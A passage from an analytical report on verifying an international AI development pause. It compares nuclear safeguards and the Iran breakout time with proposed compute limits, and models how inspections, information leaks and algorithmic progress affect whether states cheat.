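A state that cannot overtake a secret project has to stop it by other means, such as sanctions or force, which take time to organize. Some people would therefore estimate how long governments need to find and end a violation, then set the limits on AI low enough that a violator would need longer than that to succeed. Nuclear arms controllers have worked in roughly this way since the 1970s.

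### Nuclear detection goals

The IAEA plans its inspections around conversion times and significant quantities. A conversion time is its estimate of how long a state would take to make bomb parts. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material a state would need for one bomb, including processing losses. The table takes both from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary. The last column, from the 2001 edition, gives the longest time that should pass before inspectors detect that material is missing.

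| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in pure chemical compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

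The agency's principle is that detection should take about as long as conversion. As a worst case, the agency assumes that the state has already built and tested every other part of the bomb. Cochran (2005) writes in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the agency's technical advisers proposed the first figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines. The shortest conversion time has some historical support, as Cochran estimates that workers at Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

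These goals leave almost no time for a response. A state could finish its plutonium parts in ten days, and an inspector who met the one-month goal might not discover the loss until almost three weeks after that. Cochran adds that a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or even for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to the UN Security Council. Inspections are also less frequent than the goals require.

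The agency chooses its detection probabilities when it plans how many items to check, and does not derive them from the time needed to make a weapon. The 2001 glossary gives 90 percent as the "high" level and 20 percent as the "low" one. Suppose a store holds 100 identical containers, and a state would have to empty ten of them to get a significant quantity. Inspectors who open 20 at random have a 90 percent chance of finding an empty one. If they open only two, the chance is 19 percent.

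The chance of detection depends on how much material the violator needs. Cochran has argued for cutting the official quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth. At that level, the state in the example would have to empty only two containers, and the same 20 checks would have a 36 percent chance of finding an empty one. Even if the inspectors followed their plan exactly, their chance of success would be less than half of what they believed.

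### One year for Iran

Inspecting more often would not help much against a state that can finish its work in ten days. The alternative is to keep the state further from a bomb, which the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to do. In those negotiations, "breakout time", the counterpart of catch-up time, meant the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), Iran's breakout time was weeks when the talks began. American negotiators had instructions to raise it to a year and hold it there for a decade or more.

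They chose a year to leave time for a response. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, reports that the United States considered a year long enough to organize diplomatic or military action. A separate fact sheet from the institute divides the year into time to detect a violation and time to act on it. If Iran did nothing to hide a violation, inspectors would notice it within perhaps two weeks at worst, but disputes and administrative delays could easily take several months, so most of the year was for deciding what to do.

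The negotiators then set limits to produce the breakout time they wanted. Breakout time depends on how many centrifuges a state runs, how much uranium it has in stock and how far that uranium has been enriched, so they could allow more of one in exchange for less of another. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* explains that the deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges for ten years and keep 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.5 percent.

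A rough calculation shows why 5,060 centrifuges would need about a year to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, or SWU. Cochran quotes an estimate that producing 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, about one bomb's worth by the IAEA's standard, takes 5,000 SWU. The United States estimated that each Iranian centrifuge could do 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them would need 12 to 13 months. Starting with partly enriched uranium would save much of the work, so the deal had to limit the stockpile as well.

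Even this calculation was disputed. Iran said a centrifuge produced 0.66 SWU a year, which would stretch the same work to 18 months. The Washington Institute considers the machines' performance unknown. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) objects that the official estimate assumed Iran would add no centrifuges for a year after expelling the inspectors. Research on better centrifuges could also have shortened the time needed, even while Iran kept to the limits.

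Critics also doubted that a year would leave enough time to respond. The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* argues from the previous eleven years of dealing with Iran that a year would probably be too short to detect a violation and act on it. The one-year figure was also based on the assumption that Iran would use its known facilities. In what the Washington Institute calls a "sneak-out", Iran might enrich uranium partway at a declared plant and finish at a hidden one.

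The deal instead broke down because the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, after which Iran began to exceed the limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), Iran calibrated these violations to gain leverage. A long breakout time can keep a party's departure from becoming an emergency within weeks, though it cannot prevent the departure.

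### Breakout time for AI

A proposal published online in September 2026, shortly before the Trump-Xi summit, applies the Iranian model to AI. It would cap AI development at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need at least two to three years to reach dangerous AI. The proposal defines dangerous AI as AI that can improve itself without human help or could enable an attack with biological weapons.

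On this view, freezing AI at its present level could be a mistake even if present models are harmless. Today's models help researchers build the next ones, so progress speeds up, and the last stretch before dangerous AI may be the quickest. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 12 months to get from 60 to 80 percent of the way to dangerous AI, and six months to get the rest of the way. A pause at 80 percent would then leave a catch-up time of six months, compared with 18 months for a pause at 60 percent.

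If a response takes four months, the higher frontier leaves two months for detection and the lower one leaves 14. At the earlier rate of 0.05 findings a month, the probability of detection is 10 percent with the higher frontier and 50 percent with the lower. To reach 50 percent with the higher frontier, a government would have to find secret projects at seven times that rate, and it may well be easier to lower the frontier.

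The argument for a margin of two to three years is that nobody can estimate the distance to dangerous AI precisely, so it is better to aim for three years and get one than to aim for one and get four months. With a six-month response and the same detection rate, a true catch-up time of three years gives a detection probability of 78 percent. If the true figure is one year, the probability is 26 percent, which is below the one-third threshold in the basic example. Limits that aimed for three years but left only one would therefore fail to deter cheating unless governments could detect projects faster or respond sooner.

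Meeting the target also requires giving up existing capabilities. The author thinks that AI is only one to two years from full self-improvement at the current pace, and proposes that companies destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But a violator could still start from the best models that anyone can already download, which the author places six to eight months behind the leaders. Together, these estimates imply that a project that kept up the current pace would reach dangerous AI in 18 to 32 months, even if every company destroyed its private models.

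The rest of the time would have to come from limits on computing power, to slow the project down. Governments could trade a limit on chips against a limit on the best model, as with Iran's centrifuges and uranium. The author suggests that a pause that allowed models up to GPT-6 might have the same breakout time as one that allowed only the weaker Fable 5.0 but twice as many chips. If someone published a more efficient training method, the authorities would lower the permitted frontier again.

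### A treaty built on computing limits

A much more detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, potentially for decades.

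The treaty would allow anyone to keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. Within 120 days, states would have to move every larger cluster into a declared facility that inspectors could visit. The other main limits are on the size of training runs. The table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each limit, assuming they run at half their full speed in a fast, low-precision format.

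| Size of training run | Rule above this size | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | New training needs approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | No further training of models that predate the treaty | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | No training | 2 years |

The cluster limit makes the training limits hard to evade. A violator who stays within 16 chips needs two years for a run that reaches the banned size, and going faster requires gathering more chips and risking discovery. The weak point is further training of an existing model, which takes only 73 days. Between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of them are free to download, so a violator could start from one of these instead of training a model from scratch.

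For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the code in person, and developers could use only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had been doing forbidden research, so the inspections would help detect secret projects as well as restrain declared ones.

A ban on research into better algorithms and chips would keep the limits effective. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After one year of such progress, the two-year job on 16 chips would take eight months. The treaty could also cap the annual production of AI chips, so that no state could build up a large stock and then withdraw.

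This plan tolerates far fewer hidden chips than Plan A does. At the speed assumed in the table, 1,000 hidden H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. The AI Futures Project considers 1.5 million a typical number for China to hide, and that many could in principle do it in 11 minutes. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips as well as their share of the total.

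But a run of 10^24 FLOP is not a breakout. Scher and colleagues chose the figure because it was slightly below the training runs of strong models in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24. They did not calculate it from a target warning time, and they call their numbers best guesses. By their estimate of algorithmic progress, after one year a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had previously taken 3 × 10^24, about as much as DeepSeek-V3 used. A treaty signed now might therefore need a lower limit.

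The draft's focus on training is also dated. It concentrates on training because, as of August 2025, running existing models did not seem to advance AI research much. Scher and colleagues warn that if it did, inspectors would also have to monitor how models are used, which is harder. According to the breakout-time proposal, GPT-6 has come close to this point, which is why the proposal calls for destroying models that the treaty would let people keep using.

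### What a violator gains when the agreement collapses

Long warning is of limited use if the violator is far ahead by the time the agreement breaks down. Aarne and Petrie treat the size of this head start as the main test of whether an agreement is stable. In their model, continued cooperation is worth 1, and a state that breaks the agreement gets, on average,

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning the race.

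If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, cheating is worthwhile only for a state with a better than 74 percent chance of winning, since 1/(1.5 × 0.9) is 0.74. Between equal rivals, a violator caught at once has about a 50 percent chance of winning, and that chance rises the longer its project stays hidden. If states value winning more, at 2, the threshold falls to 56 percent, only slightly above the chance of a violator caught at once.

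Aarne and Petrie use this test to compare two ways of controlling chips. In one, the chips report what their owners do with them, so a state that learns of a violation can drop the agreement and start racing immediately. In the other, the chips are locked so that they cannot do forbidden work, but a state that had secretly learned to defeat the lock could race ahead while its rival's chips were still locked. They therefore expect agreements based on reporting to be more stable, unless a violator could win within hours. They found that implausible in 2025, although the day-long intelligence explosion that Forethought derives for the end of Plan A would come close.

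They do not compare high limits with low ones, but their reasoning can be extended to that comparison. A project that stays hidden for six months has covered three quarters of an eight-month path to dangerous AI, but only a sixth of a 36-month path. The same detection delay is therefore less harmful when the frontier is lower.

A large stock of permitted chips shortens the warning time. Forethought compares such a stock to dry tinder, and Aarne and Petrie call it a compute overhang. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has this problem because it keeps existing chips in use. They acknowledge that if states dismantled the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others much longer to intervene. They keep the chips because people benefit from them and because they believe inspectors can track them. Gathering the chips in known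 places would also make it easier for other states to disable them if a government openly broke the treaty.

### The price of lower limits

The most obvious drawback of such limits is that nobody gets to use the AI they prevent. Scher and colleagues accept that under their treaty people would forgo useful abilities, industry and financial markets would suffer, and America would give up its lead. They would reduce the loss by keeping existing models available and exempting safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

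The lost benefits also weaken deterrence, because a state that gains less from the agreement has less reason to keep it. If stricter limits reduce the value of compliance in the basic example from 2 to 1.5, the threshold detection probability rises from one third to one half. At 0.05 findings a month, the window for detection must then grow from 8.1 months to 13.9. Limits that reduce the value of compliance this much must therefore add almost six months to the catch-up time before they improve deterrence at all. This calculation supports strict limits if governments fear a race, since the lost benefits are then small compared with the danger, and counts against them if governments mainly want economic growth.

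Lower limits also bring more actors within reach of the frontier. If companies destroyed their best models, everyone with enough chips could start from the same downloadable ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that the next competitor would catch up a couple of years into a pause by both countries. An agreement meant to last for decades therefore has to cover the whole world.

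Inspectors would also have more to watch. Many companies and universities could afford a cluster just above the 16-chip limit, and clusters of that size are much harder to find than large data centers. The research ban would require governments to track people. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 researchers at the leading AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work, but millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Watching the few hundred would be manageable, but monitoring would be much harder if a small team with an unconventional idea could make the decisive advance.

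The hardest problem is estimating how close a project is to a system that nobody has yet built. Nuclear planners knew how much uranium a bomb takes and could compare their conversion times with what happened in 1945. Even so, American and Iranian estimates of a centrifuge's output differed by about half. For AI, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no one knows what size of training run would produce a dangerous system, or can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained.

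A government can allow for this by aiming for more warning time than it needs. If it needs at least a year and its estimate might be three times too long, it should aim for three years, as the September proposal does. If the estimate might be ten times too long, it should aim for ten. But each extra year means giving up more, and the evidence for the extra caution will be weakest before anyone has come close to dangerous AI.

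Governments would also have to tighten the limits as estimates changed. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. A government that would lose its best model would have a strong motive to dispute the new estimate, and governments would have no agreed measurement to settle the argument.

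## The view that adequate detection is out of reach or too intrusive

Many people doubt that a government could ever have a high enough probability of detecting a secret project, even with plenty of money and time. Inspections thorough enough to deter cheating may reveal so much that no state could safely allow them. And some of the work an agreement would ban, such as inventing better algorithms, may leave almost nothing for inspectors to find.

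### How inspections can endanger the state that allows them

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to limit their arms because inspectors would learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why these agreements are rare, since an honest state could open its territory and prove that it was complying.

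Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by using what it has learned, in an attack or an arms race, than by keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more transparency than that limit allows, the agreement fails at every level of inspection.

In the basic example, compliance is worth 2, an open race 0 and an unanswered breakout 3, so the lower limit on the chance of detection is one third. Without inspections, a state that drops the agreement gets 0. Suppose that every ten percentage points of detection probability adds 0.4 to this payoff, because the state enters the race knowing its rival's weaknesses. If the inspections reveal more, every ten points adds 0.8.

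| Detection probability | Value of cheating in secret | Value of exploiting inspections, mild leak | Value of exploiting inspections, severe leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 33% | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

The agreement holds only if neither cheating nor exploiting the inspections is worth more than 2. With the mild leak, any detection probability from 33 to 50 percent meets this condition. With the severe leak, no probability does, because cheating is worth more than 2 below 33 percent and exploiting the inspections is worth more than 2 above 25 percent. The agreement also fails with the mild leak if a breakout is worth 6, because the lower limit then rises to 67 percent, above the upper limit of 50 percent.

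Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections leaked nothing, some imperfect level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. A bigger budget would not help in their model, though it might in Gan's, where cost limits monitoring. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend their model to a case where both states arm and each inspects the other, and a severe enough leak on either side rules out a deal.

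How intrusive inspections are depends on how many places inspectors must visit and what other secrets those places hold. To check a ban on producing nuclear material, inspectors need to visit a few large plants. If countries could produce the material but not turn it into weapons, inspectors might have to visit many military bases, because weapons work is small-scale, quick and easy to pass off as testing ordinary explosives.

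### The tests that the 1963 treaty left out

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. Scientists from both sides had already reached a technical agreement, but according to the American National Academies, the negotiators were soon far apart on how on-site inspections would work. Seismologists could not always tell underground tests from earthquakes, so inspections were needed for those tests. In an oral history from ADST (2016), a diplomatic archive, an American participant recalled that the United States would accept no plan without inspections.

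The two sides then haggled over the number of visits a year. According to Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, the Western powers asked for 20 in 1961, then 12 to 20, then eight to ten, and in March 1963 seven. Better seismology had allowed them to ask for fewer. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said three were enough and any more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

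In July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared the inspectors to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room. Khrushchev answered that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as that person looked away. The treaty they signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, because that ban needed no inspections, but it still allowed underground tests.

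Khrushchev's fear was plausible. A secret American paper from 1963, which Coe and Vaynman cite, concluded that the Soviet Union worried mainly that access to its territory would reveal targets for a strike on its forces. The Soviet Union had agreed in 1959 to inspections in Antarctica, where this danger did not arise.

The case fits the two limits well, but it does not rule out that some number of visits would have worked. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that three and seven were both political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and that the sides also disagreed about procedures. Still, the Western demand fell by almost two thirds, and the Soviet offer then fell to zero. Better detection technology reduced the transparency that one side needed but did not make the other side willing to provide it.

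The partial treaty still allowed underground tests, and the United States began preparing larger ones that same August. An AI agreement that covered only activities outsiders can easily see might likewise push AI work into forms that are harder to detect.

### What inspectors of AI might learn

Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a deal that would require the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. To check a declared run, inspectors might ask how many chips it uses, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. A rival could learn from the answers how fast the state can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites are used for national-security work.

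Even if each summary report reveals little, a series of them might show the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially to a rival that also has satellite images and hiring records. The rival can store the reports and analyze them later with better AI, so a state that admits inspectors has to guess what future systems could infer.

Daley expects a cycle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, leaving its rival in doubt. Politicians and officials in the rival country then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the first state more afraid of spying. Better monitoring technology can speed up the cycle, because the analysis that finds a forbidden training run can also uncover unrelated secrets.

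The problem is worse when military and civilian work look alike and share the same buildings. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how such technologies affect arms control, and Daley uses their comparison of missiles with biology. A missile silo is large and immobile and has no civilian counterpart, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An AI data center falls between the two, because it is conspicuous but the same chips may serve paying customers and an intelligence agency on the same day. Harack and colleagues mention Vaynman and Volpe among earlier writers who concluded that verifying AI agreements would be politically infeasible.

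### Research that leaves little trace

Developers need data, algorithms and computing hardware to build an AI model. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about verification overall, but they consider hardware by far the easiest of the three to control. A state can hardly prove that nobody has copied a set of data. To control algorithms, it would have to control the people who invent them, and it may be very reluctant to show its best algorithms to a rival. Satellite images reveal the rough size of a data center but not what its chips compute. Harack and colleagues describe most details of AI development as "invisible by default".

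Daley worries that a more efficient algorithm could let a developer reach a forbidden ability through a permitted training run. Developers can also give a reasoning model new abilities without more training by letting it compute for longer before it answers. An inspector who measured every training run correctly would still miss both kinds of improvement.

A state also cannot easily prove that it has no hidden team working on a better algorithm, though it can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. The more likely an inspection was to catch cheating, the more a clean result should reassure the state's rival. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is cheating. If its monitoring would catch 90 percent of cheaters, finding nothing should lower that estimate to about 2 percent. If the monitoring would catch only 10 percent, as may be true for research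 that uses few chips, the estimate should fall only to about 18 percent.

Iraq shows where such doubt can lead. Coe and Vaynman report that it had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that hid the weapons programs and protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had a reason to keep inspectors out even with no weapons to hide. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. In 2002, American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence of continuing programs, but they expected to find little because Iraq was skilled at concealment. They concluded that the programs continued, and the invasion followed in 2003.

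Coe and Vaynman believe that full inspections would have prevented the war, though this is hard to know. The case does suggest that a state protecting an unrelated secret can look just like a cheater. An AI laboratory that refuses to show its algorithms would have the same problem.

### Checking compliance without learning secrets

Arms controllers have sometimes confirmed one fact while learning little else. In the 1980s the United States wanted to confirm that a Soviet factory had stopped making a banned missile, the SS-20. The factory also made a similar-looking missile that was permitted, and examining each one by hand would have revealed its design. American officials devised a sensor for the factory exit that could identify the banned missile without revealing the details of the others. The sensor helped make possible the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated land-based intermediate-range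 missiles. It also helped that Soviet leaders had decided their generals were exaggerating the danger of inspections.

Harack and colleagues propose a digital counterpart, in which software checks records of each computation inside a data center that both states have built and secured, so that neither sees the other's model weights or training data. This addresses the fear of exposure. In the example above, halving the severe leak would reduce it to the mild one and make an agreement possible again. But the method covers only hardware that inspectors know about, and Daley considers it unproven that any such system could withstand a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, which are much more limited than monitoring a country's data centers. Daley would require that the inspected state be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept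 and passed on.

Inspectors can limit their intrusion by examining only a sample of computing jobs. Harack and colleagues consider a cheater who splits a forbidden training run into a thousand small jobs. If inspectors examine one job in 200 at random, leaving the other 99.5 percent private, and recognize every forbidden job they see, they have a 99 percent chance of catching at least one. If they recognize only one in five of the forbidden jobs they examine, the chance is still 63 percent. Sampling works well against cheating at declared data centers, but inspectors cannot sample jobs at a site they don't know about.

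States could also hand the inspections to an international body that reports only whether each side is complying. In principle this keeps inspections from exposing one state's secrets to the other, provided that both trust the body to be impartial and to protect what it learns. But the inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, and the CIA still infiltrated their operation. In the test-ban talks, Khrushchev objected to a detection system run by a single administrator and wanted a body of three. A third party therefore reduces exposure only to the extent that the states can agree on who runs it and who guards its files, and it is no better than they are at finding hidden research.

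Data centers may be easier to open to inspectors than weapons factories. Harack and colleagues argue that someone walking through one would notice little beyond the layout, equipment and cables, which are what an inspector goes there to see. INF Treaty inspectors worked at far more sensitive sites. This is a good answer to the fear of physical visits, especially if governments keep AI hardware away from military equipment. But it does not settle Daley's concern about digital records, and armed forces may still refuse to reveal where their chips are.

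Another approach is to limit what a rival can already see from outside. In 1964 the Americans and Soviets failed to agree on a freeze on their missile forces, which they could not have verified without inspectors. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos and submarines, though not the missiles, so the two countries limited silos and submarines in the SALT I agreement. In the example, suppose satellites and spies provide a 20 percent chance of detection on their own. Inspections then have to add only 13 percentage points. Even with the severe leak, exploiting the inspections is worth about 1.1, and the agreement holds.

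### Hidden ideas still need hardware

None of these methods would reveal a new algorithm in a researcher's notebook. The best reply to that part of the objection is that the algorithm needs chips to run on. Harack and colleagues contrast AI with cyberweapons, which someone might build on a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware. In 2025, even a moderately important AI system cost at least tens of millions of dollars to train. The more of the world's chips inspectors can account for, the fewer remain for a secret project, unless a state also has a secret chip factory. Inspectors can therefore limit what a hidden algorithm can do even if they never find it.

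This reply gets weaker as algorithms improve, because a secret team can then do more with the same hidden chips while the inspectors' chip count stays the same. How much that matters depends on how quickly a team with so few chips could turn its discovery into a decisive lead.

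## How quickly a secret project could overtake a paused rival

Estimates of catch-up time range from about four months to more than a decade, partly because they consider different kinds of cheaters. A state that secretly kept its whole national research program running would catch up much faster than one working with a small hidden stock of chips. Passing a paused rival also takes less time than building a lead large enough to dominate it.

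### Why the last part of the gap takes longest

Gan models a leader that stops and a follower that secretly continues. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount, a, each month. The follower also borrows knowledge that the leader has already produced, which closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. If the gap is G₀ when the leader stops, the follower draws level after

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG₀/a.

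The ratio u compares borrowed progress with the follower's own progress at the moment the leader stops.

Suppose the gap is 100 units and the follower is covering 16.7 units a month, so it is six months behind. Borrowing supplies 13.3 of those monthly units (δ = 0.133) and its own research supplies 3.4, which makes u about 3.9. After six months the follower has closed only 69 units, because there is less left to borrow as the gap shrinks. Its speed has dropped to 7.5 units a month, and the last 31 units take another six months. Catching up therefore takes 12 months, twice the original lag.

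The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption, though. Gan takes both it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project's judgments, then calculates that the follower must be borrowing about 80 percent of its progress for the two to be consistent. If the lag were four months, the share would have to be 94 percent, and if it were eight months, 58 percent. Nobody has measured the true share. If the follower does most of its own research, it would probably close a six-month gap in much less than a year.

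Gan also runs a fuller version, in which compute grows and better AI speeds up research. In it, halving the rate of borrowing lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Better security and tighter chip controls would both delay the follower, but only by a few months.

### The window shrinks during the pause

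Both states keep adding chips during a pause to serve customers and do safety research. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months and that the pace of research is proportional to its square root, so the pace of research doubles every year. A secret project that starts later in the pause has more chips and can close the same gap faster. The table shows the effect when the other side can restart immediately, which makes the response window equal to the catch-up time.

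| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The two states in this example will pay for monitoring that produces at most 0.056 findings a month. That rate deters cheating only while the window is at least 6.9 months, so cooperation lasts until month 18.9. If the states never raised monitoring above its starting level, the probability of detection would fall from 32 percent at the start to 17 percent by month 24.

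An agreement that sets a fixed deadline for detection can fail in the same way. Suppose inspectors must find any secret project within a year. If a project starts in month 12 of the pause and they find it ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the project will already have overtaken the leader 8.6 months after it started.

Gan's limit depends heavily on the inputs. It moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and to month 10.9 if restarting takes two. Faster chip growth, with compute doubling every three months, also moves it to month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. An agreement that required both states to do the same amount of safety research, and to verify that they do it, would extend cooperation to month 25.5 by making it safer and so more valuable.

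Plan A expects chips to accumulate much more slowly by the time its five-year pause starts, so the pause may be less hopeless than Gan's timeline suggests. Forethought quotes a growth rate of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034, which would double the stock every one to three years. Gan also assumes that the cheater's research capacity grows along with its country's. That assumption fits a state that misuses its declared data centers, but a sealed site with a fixed number of chips would gain only from better algorithms.

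### Similar rivals and decisive leads

The window is shorter between similar rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and borrows nothing, catches up in 4.4 months. It makes the same progress faster than the leader did because it has more chips than the leader had at that stage. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the two states will pay for. At Gan's price, an agreement with such a follower could start only if it were at least 11.6 months behind. If the follower had a quarter of the leader's compute, a gap of 4.9 months would be enough.

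If the two states have equally capable AI, a secret project is ahead from its first day. If merely passing the rival is decisive, there is then no response window, and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. The alternative is to assume that a breakout requires a lead of a certain size, which Gan measures in the next table by how far a full-speed program would get in its first few months.

| Lead needed for a breakout | Window at the start (months) | Window after a year (months) | Cooperation lasts until |
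|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | never starts |
| 6 months | 6.0 | 3.3 | never starts |
| 9 months | 9.0 | 5.1 | month 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.0 | 7.0 | month 12.4 |
| 18 months | 18.0 | 11.2 | month 22.8 |

Gan's main example treats passing the frozen leader as decisive, but the model itself gives some reason to doubt this. The model's final milestone is AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out a full 36-month pause, the follower overtakes, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to borrow from, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. If winning means arriving first, this follower cannot break out successfully, so the 12-month window matters only if the follower can use a temporary lead while it lasts.

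Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. They add that this might not happen, because even superhuman AI would have to wait for physical experiments and new supply chains, and rivals might copy its advances. A lead of a few months might be enough to break into a rival's networks, but is less likely to be enough to design, build and deploy a new class of weapon.

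### How fast the computing requirement falls

As algorithms improve, a secret project needs less compute to match a paused rival. For their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues assumed that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

Estimates of the rate range from two to 60 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six from a 2024 study. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of three times a year for the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and of 3.5 and ten times a year for the whole process. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of three to 60. The table applies some of these rates to a job that takes 10,000 chips today.

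| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed after three years | Time until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3,000 | 23 years |
| 3 times | 370 | 8 years |
| 10 times | 10 | 4 years |
| 60 times | less than one | 2 years |

The last column only extends the trend, and large models may not fit on one chip no matter how efficient training becomes. Still, an agreement based on counting chips could work for decades at the lowest rate but would be close to useless within a few years at the highest. *The Closing Window* similarly argues that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

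The disagreement arises partly because models are hard to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common scale of capability and measures how much capability rose each year at roughly constant training compute. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units, with a median of about 0.4, and a range this wide makes the data a poor basis for a treaty limit.

The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the project. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. Cunningham and colleagues report resulting estimates of 2.5 times a year at the frontier but only 1.5 times at small scale.

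This is reassuring for an agreement that leaves a cheater with a few thousand chips, but less so for Plan A. Its 500,000 hidden chips could do about four times as much computation in 100 days as the largest training run known to Berg and Ho when they wrote *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025).

### What a project can do with few chips

Researchers use most of their compute to try things out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went to experiments and other work. A secret project with few chips would therefore have to test fewer ideas or test them at a smaller scale.

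It is unclear how much having less compute would slow a secret project. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates whether more research labor can make up for less compute, and gets opposite answers from two models. In the first, labor substitutes well for compute. The second assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, and in that model extra labor achieves almost nothing without extra compute. Chan and colleagues think the evidence is mixed, because small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate from some very small ones.

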